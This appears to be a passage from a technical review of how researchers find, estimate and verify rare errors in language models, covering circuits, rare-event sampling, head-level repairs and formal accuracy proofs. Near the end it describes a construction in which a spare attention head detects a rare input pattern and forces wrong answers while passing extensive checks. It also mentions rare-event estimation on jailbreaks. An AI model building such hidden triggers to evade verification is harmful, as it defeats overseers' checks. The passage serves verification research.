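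Even circuits that reliably differ in structure may share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. It also found that a looser test, which keeps all of a selected component's outgoing connections instead of just the selected ones, could inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

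Even with more failures and a strict correction, a comparison may not reveal a cause. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* compared 24,576 features of GPT-2 small on 61 failed and 239 successful IOI prompts. After correction, 146 features differed significantly. The strongest, a feature for cryptographic keys, was about 56 times as active on failures. It responded to prompts in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model failed 42 of those 45 prompts. Removing the feature didn't help, as the number of correct answers fell from three to two. On new prompts sampled with other random seeds, the model still failed most of the "keys" prompts, but the feature ranked first in only one of five samples. The feature may therefore just reflect the presence of the word "keys", which is a reliable sign of failure.

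### More than one cause

A few failures may also not include every cause of error. If one cause produces 80% of errors and another 20%, five failures have a 33% chance of all coming from the first. It takes 14 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing the second cause at least once.

Averaging over a mixture of failures can also be misleading. Suppose restoring one head's output completely repairs two of five failures and does nothing for the other three. The average recovery is 40%, which makes it look as if the head plays a partial role in every failure. Reporting the five results separately would avoid this mistake.

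Zhang and colleagues found at least two ways that heads omitted from the manual circuit can cause errors. In one example, these heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition and name-mover heads, and the model answered "Courtney" instead of "Sara". In another, they changed the keys at the correct name, "Katie". A name mover then retrieved "Katie" less and a negative name mover suppressed it more, so the model answered "Vanessa". Both produce a wrong name, so the output alone doesn't show which one occurred.

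In other cases, a sound mechanism may be active when the model fails. *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes language models' mistakes with balanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms that outweigh sound ones. A researcher who found the sound mechanism active on a failing input could wrongly conclude that it caused the error.

Collecting failures from several training runs increases the sample, but it may also increase the number of causes, because flip-flop models differ so much from seed to seed. Head 3 in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in another, so researchers can't simply add up results head by head.

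### Finding an input to patch from

Tracing a failure by activation patching works best with a nearly identical input that the model gets right. Researchers can often create one by editing the failing input, but the edit may remove whatever caused the failure.

Suppose a flip-flop model answers 1 when the stored bit is 0. There are at least three ways to edit the string:

- **Change the latest write to 1.** The answer 1 is now correct, but the model gives the same answer to both strings. If its logit difference in favour of 1 is +0.5 on the original and +6 on the edited string, patching can trace the 5.5 logits that the written bit contributes. It doesn't explain why the original stayed above zero.
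- **Move the write closer to the read.** If the distance caused the error, this removes the cause. Many activations will also differ simply because the tokens have moved, so a patch may pick up components that had no part in the failure.
- **Flip an ignored bit.** A typical training string has about 205 of these. If flipping one of them corrects the answer, it may have been the cause, or the decision may have been so close that almost any change would tip it. Flipping the others one at a time would help to tell. If 100 different flips all correct the answer, no single bit deserves the blame.

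Replacing the keys with a drink in the "keys" prompts would usually make the model succeed. But patching between the two versions would highlight everything in the model that distinguishes keys from drinks, most of which may be irrelevant to choosing a name. Méloux and colleagues found that changing only the strength of the noise they used to corrupt an input changed which connections appeared important.

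### Small errors that cross a threshold

All of this assumes there is a faulty part to find. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose instead that on long, repetitive tasks, many small attention errors add up until they push the output to a wrong token. They treat a language model as a slightly inaccurate copy of an error-free model. The difference between the two models' final vectors is the error vector, and in their account the answer is wrong if the length of this vector exceeds a threshold τ at any point in the output.

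They assume that the largest error vector has q independent components, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²c², where c is the length of the task. The variance grows with c² because they expect errors on similar tokens to point in the same direction. If 100 errors of size 1 line up, they add up to 100, whereas independent errors would typically add up to about 10. The probability that the error stays below the threshold is then

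accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r = qσ²/τ² is the noise rate, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. Γ is the gamma function, and γ(x, y) is the same integral stopped at y:

γ(x, y) = ∫₀^y t^(x−1) e^(−t) dt

For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). The table shows what it predicts for r = 0.0001.

| Length c | rc² | Accuracy | Error rate |
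|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04 | practically 100% | 1 in 72 billion |
| 30 | 0.09 | 99.9985% | 1 in 67,000 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 98% | 1 in 55 |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 1 in 2.7 |

If each token instead had the same independent chance of error, a model with 63% accuracy at length 100 would have about 80% at length 50 and 91% at length 20. Raju and Netrapalli report that a formula based on this assumption doesn't fit their data well. Their own formula predicts a long stretch of nearly perfect accuracy followed by a steep fall.

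They tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding and multiplying numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They gave about 200,000 prompts to three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) and fitted r and q separately for each model and task. The formula matched most of the accuracy curves well, but it overestimated Flash's accuracy at reversing short lists.

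The curve failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would break the assumption of a single, slightly inaccurate model. When they made Pro follow a fixed procedure, its results fitted the curve. That supports their explanation, but the fitted q was only 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of error directions.

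Raju and Netrapalli didn't observe attention directly in any of these tests. They inferred the attention errors from how accuracy changed with length, and another process that accumulates noise could produce a similar curve. It is also unclear how the errors add up, because assuming independent errors, whose variance grows with c instead of c², fits equally well on average. They prefer c² because it gives values of q that are easier to interpret.

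They also tried to help Flash focus its attention by having it rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that each digit had a label for its place. Flash's accuracy rose above what Pro achieved with the ordinary prompt. We would expect this if unfocused attention caused the errors, but the new prompt also changed the method of calculation and told the model to check its work carefully.

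The part of the curve most relevant to remaining errors is where accuracy is almost perfect, and these tests measure it poorly. Raju and Netrapalli usually took 200 samples at each length. Even if all 200 answers are correct, the error rate could be as high as 1.5%, so the tests couldn't distinguish an error rate of 1 in 67,000 from 1 in 72 billion.

If the model is right, a failure may not have a single faulty part. Suppose the threshold is 1 and 100 attention errors of 0.0101 each add up to 1.01. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 0.9999 and corrects the answer, so a researcher who tested only one would think it was the cause. If each error is 0.0105 instead, the total is 1.05, and removing any one leaves it above the threshold, so testing them one at a time would not identify a cause. In both cases, the most accurate explanation is that the total error exceeded the threshold.

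### Can near-misses stand in for failures?

One reply to these problems is that researchers don't need failures, because the logit differences on successful inputs also carry information about the fault. A read that the model gets right by 0.2 logits may show the same fault as one it gets wrong by 0.2. The threshold model supports this, since an error vector just below the threshold differs little from one just above it.

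Near-misses, in which the right answer wins by a small margin, are much more common than failures. Suppose the right answer's lead over the runner-up follows a normal distribution with a mean of 6 logits and a standard deviation of 1.5. Among 353,875 reads, we can expect about 11 failures and 140 successes with a lead of less than 1 logit. If the same process produces the whole distribution, those 140 near-misses are a good substitute for the failures.

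Correct answers with small leads aren't a good substitute for failures when a model fails by switching to a different behaviour. Some of the heads that Liu and colleagues sharpened attended strongly to an obsolete write. A model that relies on such a head may give the wrong answer by a wide margin, with few close calls. The obsolete write also has a 50% chance of holding the same bit as the latest one, in which case the model gives the right answer with high confidence despite using the wrong write. A search for small leads would miss these successes, even though they share the failure's cause.

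Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that had equally small margins. On science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers, but only 46.7% of those with matched margins. It reproduced 54.9% of the errors, so it reproduced close successes no more often than failures. For Gemma 2 2B on an easier set of questions, matching margins still left gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points between right answers and errors at several circuit sizes. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit they tested.

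A single cause could produce the IOI result, so it doesn't show that near-misses and failures have different causes. Suppose the omitted heads lower the right answer's lead by 1 logit on every prompt. Without those heads, the circuit is right by 1.3 when the model is right by 0.3, so it gives the same answer, but it is right by 0.7 when the model is wrong by 0.3, so it gives a different one. The Llama result doesn't show that the causes are the same either, because an imprecise circuit will often get close decisions wrong whatever made them close.

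Near-misses are therefore more useful for suggesting a cause than for confirming it. Even five real failures can test a specific suggestion made in advance. Suppose the claim is that one fault causes at least 90% of errors. If that were true, the chance that none of five independent failures shows the fault would be at most 1 in 100,000, so seeing it in none of them would rule the claim out. If all five show it, the fault's true share of errors could still be as low as 55% at 95% confidence.

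## Finding failures without waiting for them

Researchers can search for the rare inputs that make a model fail, or work out from its weights which inputs should make it fail, instead of running it on ordinary inputs until it makes enough mistakes to study. They can also study a more common error, or try to prove that errors are rare.

### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the new distribution, then

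P(failure) = E_q[ F(x) · p(x) / q(x) ]

F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q.

The sparse flip-flop strings could serve as q. Suppose a model fails exactly when none of the 100 instructions before a read is a write. This happens for about 27 in a million ordinary reads but 37% of sparse ones. Out of 10,000 sparse reads, about 3,660 would fail. Each failure would be weighted by the ratio of the two probabilities, (0.9 / 0.99)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000726. The estimated failure rate for ordinary reads is then 3,660 × 0.0000726 / 10,000, or about 27 in a million. A sample of 10,000 ordinary reads would contain only 0.27 failures on average.

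The method counts only failures on strings that q produces, and most of those strings contain few writes. If the model also fails on strings with many writes, the method will almost never detect those failures, and the estimate will be too low.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and we measure how close each input comes to failing by subtracting the right answer's logit from the wrong answer's.

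1. Draw 1,000 inputs and keep the 100 that come closest to failure. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold.
2. Copy these inputs until there are 1,000 again. Change each copy slightly at random, and reject any change that takes it below the threshold.
3. Repeat the selection and copying until the threshold reaches the point of failure.

If this takes six rounds and a tenth of the inputs pass each time, the estimate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. The estimate requires about 6,000 inputs, plus the extra model runs for the random changes. Under ideal conditions, the standard error would be about 23% of the true probability. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million inputs to be as precise.

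Splitting works best when the score rises gradually as inputs approach failure. A model that switches to an obsolete write may have few near-misses, which splitting needs to find failures.

### What the estimators return

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods for estimating how often a given token would be a Transformer's top prediction. They tested models with one, two and four layers on random tokens of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish text. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Measuring them took about 4.3 billion inputs per model and kind of text, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

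Two of the methods use importance sampling. One samples each position separately, giving more probability to tokens that tend to raise the target's logit. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target logit, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise it together. Both find real inputs that produce the rare output.

A third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), estimates the probability of an output without having to find an input that causes it. QLD splits the model's final internal vector from each run into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Any first part can then be combined with any second part, which turns n runs into n² artificial ones.

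Importance sampling was more accurate than QLD overall. But Wu and Hilton point out that searching for an input that produces a given output can be hopeless even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, nobody could find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the outputs as random would give that output's probability.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the ranking depends on how researchers score the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the loss

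p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and importance sampling often returns zero because it finds no triggering input. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but those probabilities wouldn't be available in practice. Parulekar and Liu's loss stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

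The paper's own method, GA-AMLS, applies multilevel splitting to the model's final internal vectors instead of its input text. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. The vectors that GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any real text, so it doesn't supply failing inputs either.

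*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while the model is writing. Suppose 100 partial outputs each have a weight of 0.01, and 2 of them look likely to end in failure. The method might continue 50 copies drawn from those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and 50 drawn from the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. The weights still add up to 1. If 25 of the copies from the two end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated probability of failure is 25 × 0.0004 = 0.01.

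The estimate is unbiased however the researchers group the partial outputs, but the grouping affects efficiency. On one prompt, a 33-million-parameter story model wrote a toxic continuation about 1.2 times in 100,000. The best grouping, which used the model's internal vectors at first, was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling, while random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient. Even with the best grouping, the standard deviation between runs was larger than the average estimate. The researchers also tested the method on jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model give harmful answers.

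| Method | What it searches | Failing examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Input text | Yes, if it finds any |
| QLD | Nothing | No, only a probability |
| GA-AMLS | Internal vectors | No, only a probability |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Partial outputs | Yes, if it finds any |

None of these methods was built for copying errors or tested on them in the three papers. Importance sampling should be the easiest to adapt to flip-flop strings, because the correct answer and the probability of each string are known. Weighted ensemble sampling relies on random choices during generation, so it wouldn't help with a model that always picks the most likely next token.

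### Predicting failures from the heads

A toy experiment shows how understanding a model's heads can reveal where it will fail. A researcher trained small attention-only models on strings of 24 letters, each made of a random six-letter block repeated four times. After the first block, an induction circuit can predict every remaining letter.

The weights showed that the models followed another rule, "don't repeat the current letter". The direct path from the current token to the logits, which bypasses the heads, lowered that letter's logit, and some heads had a similar effect. This usually does little harm, because a letter rarely follows itself in a random block. But it should make predictions worse on valid strings built from blocks like `A A B B C C`. The table gives the average loss per letter.

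| Model | Random strings | Strings with doubled letters |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with smeared keys | 1.24 | 2.31 |
| Two layers | 1.40 | 2.31 |

Smeared keys mix each token's key with the previous token's, which allows induction in a single layer.

Only about 1 in 17,600 random blocks consists of three doubled letters, so a random test would rarely include one. These losses measure how much probability the models gave the right letters, not how often their top choice was wrong. They may also include the first block, where there is nothing to copy yet, which could account for part of the increase.

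The analysis also predicted how the models would behave on strings unlike those in training. It predicted that after `X Y Z R S T A B C D E F`, the two-layer model would go back to the first six letters and the one-layer model to the last six. The two-layer model had a loss of 0.73 on its predicted continuation and 6.42 on the other. The one-layer model's losses were much closer, at 0.73 on its predicted continuation and 0.99 on the other. The two models had similar losses on ordinary test strings, so those strings gave little sign of this difference.

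### An error common enough to dissect

*Failure by Interference* studies an error that models make often enough to examine in detail. It tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on closing parentheses in code. For example, after `print(str(str(123`, the model should write three closing parentheses. The models' vocabularies have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the model only has to choose the right one of the four. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two parentheses. Most did badly when it was three or four, and the four GPT-2 models were never right when it was four.

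The researchers converted the output of individual attention heads and MLP neurons into logits and checked whether the correct token scored highest of the four possible answers. They called a component sound if it was right at least 70% of the time for more than one answer. Only 7 of CodeLlama 7B's 1,024 heads met this standard. One of them was right almost every time for all four, while the whole model averaged 96%. The researchers concluded that models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones.

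Their repair, RASTEER, ranks the components by reliability and multiplies the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four parentheses. With 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every answer, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses, which the researchers couldn't explain.

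They also looked for side effects on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama solved one fewer problem, Pythia one more and Llama 2 nine more. In a separate test, the method raised Pythia's multiplication accuracy from 14% to 35% but didn't improve GPT-2 XL's.

The jump from 0% to 100% is less impressive than it sounds because the 150 test prompts for each answer were nearly identical, differing only in a three-digit number. The researchers acknowledge that their synthetic data may have exaggerated the repair's benefit.

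These errors look more like the result of faulty parts than of the accumulated noise in the threshold model, because the prompts are very short and some models gave a wrong answer every time. But the repair doesn't show which parts are faulty. Suppose the sound heads raise the right token's lead by 2 logits and everything else lowers it by 3. Multiplying the sound heads' output by 1.6 turns a deficit of 1 into a lead of 0.2. The result is the same whether the 3-logit reduction comes from one faulty head or from 300 components that contribute 0.01 each.

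The repair doesn't identify which parts work properly either. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Weakening a specific part suspected of causing the error would be a better test of whether it does. The two explanations may also apply to different errors, since a mistake that a model makes every time may have a different kind of cause from one it makes once in 100,000 reads.

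### Proving a limit on the error rate

A proof can cover every possible input, including those no test has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of a model's mechanism to prove a minimum accuracy for it. They trained 151 Transformers, each with one layer, one head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model's head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to.

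There are only about 16.8 million possible lists, so the researchers ran the model on all of them and found an average accuracy of 99.92%. A shorter proof uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. It checks only lists with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). For a list with more different numbers, the model must be right if it is right on all the simpler lists made from those numbers. This proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, with about one four-millionth of the computation.

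Still shorter proofs rely more heavily on the simplified account of the mechanism, and they guarantee about 70% at best. In effect, a proof assumes that everything the account leaves out does as much damage as possible.

The guarantees also became weaker on larger versions of the task.

| Numbers in the list | Possible values | Measured accuracy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 99.92% | 95.3% |
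| 5 | 64 | 99.90% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 64 | 99.88% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 99.72% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 99.5% | 88.4% |

For lists of more than four numbers, the measured accuracy is an estimate from importance sampling. The proven bounds are far too loose for studying the remaining errors. With four numbers, the true error rate is 0.08%, but the proof only rules out rates above about 4.7%.

All the models in the table have one layer. Adding layers makes the problem worse, because a proof has to allow for small errors growing from one layer to the next. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how this happens in a method that could replace hand-written proofs. It builds the proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by several layers. The bound on the error after layer l is

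ε_l = K_l ε_{l−1} + δ_l

K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and δ_l is the new error the layer adds. If K is 3 and δ is 0.01 in every layer, the bound is 0.4 after four layers and 32.8 after eight. The actual errors may mostly cancel, but we can't assume this in a proof without explaining why they do. For now, the method gives useful bounds for single MLP layers but not for a full model.

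A more complete explanation of a network should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses this principle to compare explanations of small networks trained on a form of abstract multiplication. But *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that such proofs, and related methods for verifying circuits, still work only on small models.

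Other guarantees are narrower. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention for a limited range of changes to one input, so they don't give an error rate. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check small circuits and doesn't aim to verify whole language models. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes replacing formal proofs with heuristic explanations. QLD, which Wu and Hilton developed at ARC, similarly assumes that two parts of a vector are independent instead of proving it.

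### Confirming a diagnosis

To confirm a diagnosis, researchers need to use the proposed cause to predict which new inputs will fail before running the model on them. They then need to show that a repair aimed at that cause removes those failures without creating errors elsewhere.

For example, the diagnosis might be that one head in a flip-flop model attends to an obsolete write whenever more than 100 ignores follow the latest write. The model should then fail on such strings when the two writes hold different bits, but not when they hold the same bit. Redirecting that head to the latest write should correct the failures, while a similar change to an unrelated head should not.

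The experiment with doubled letters passed the first test but didn't include a repair. *Failure by Interference* included a repair and checked for side effects, but the repair strengthened heads that already worked instead of correcting a specific faulty one. Training on rare strings can also remove errors without revealing what caused them.

Checking that a repair hasn't moved the errors elsewhere is difficult, because the new errors could be anywhere. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, show that such errors can escape even extensive checks. They trained 150 Transformers to recognize correct sums of two 10-bit numbers. All 150 passed extensive checks without a mistake, but ten made errors on a held-out test set of about 3.1 million examples. The median was five errors per faulty model,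 and no two models failed on the same example. Ten well-chosen examples could therefore reveal an error in each faulty model, but random sampling would need 3,010,601 examples, or about 96% of the test set, for a 95% chance of doing so.

They also prove that the number of tests needed can grow exponentially. A Transformer with one spare attention head and a slightly wider residual stream can detect one particular pattern of t input bits and force a wrong answer when that pattern appears. There are 2^t such patterns, and a single test example can rule out at most one of the resulting faulty models. With t = 30, ruling them all out takes more than a billion examples. Training may never produce models like these, though, so the theorem describes the worst case.

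Testing only where errors are more likely reduces the number of tests, but it can miss some errors. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis tested models only on correct sums and sums with one of the three highest bits wrong. For 10-bit numbers, this reduced the test set by two thirds and kept about 90% of the examples on which any model failed. For 12-bit numbers, however, one faulty model made no errors on the smaller set.
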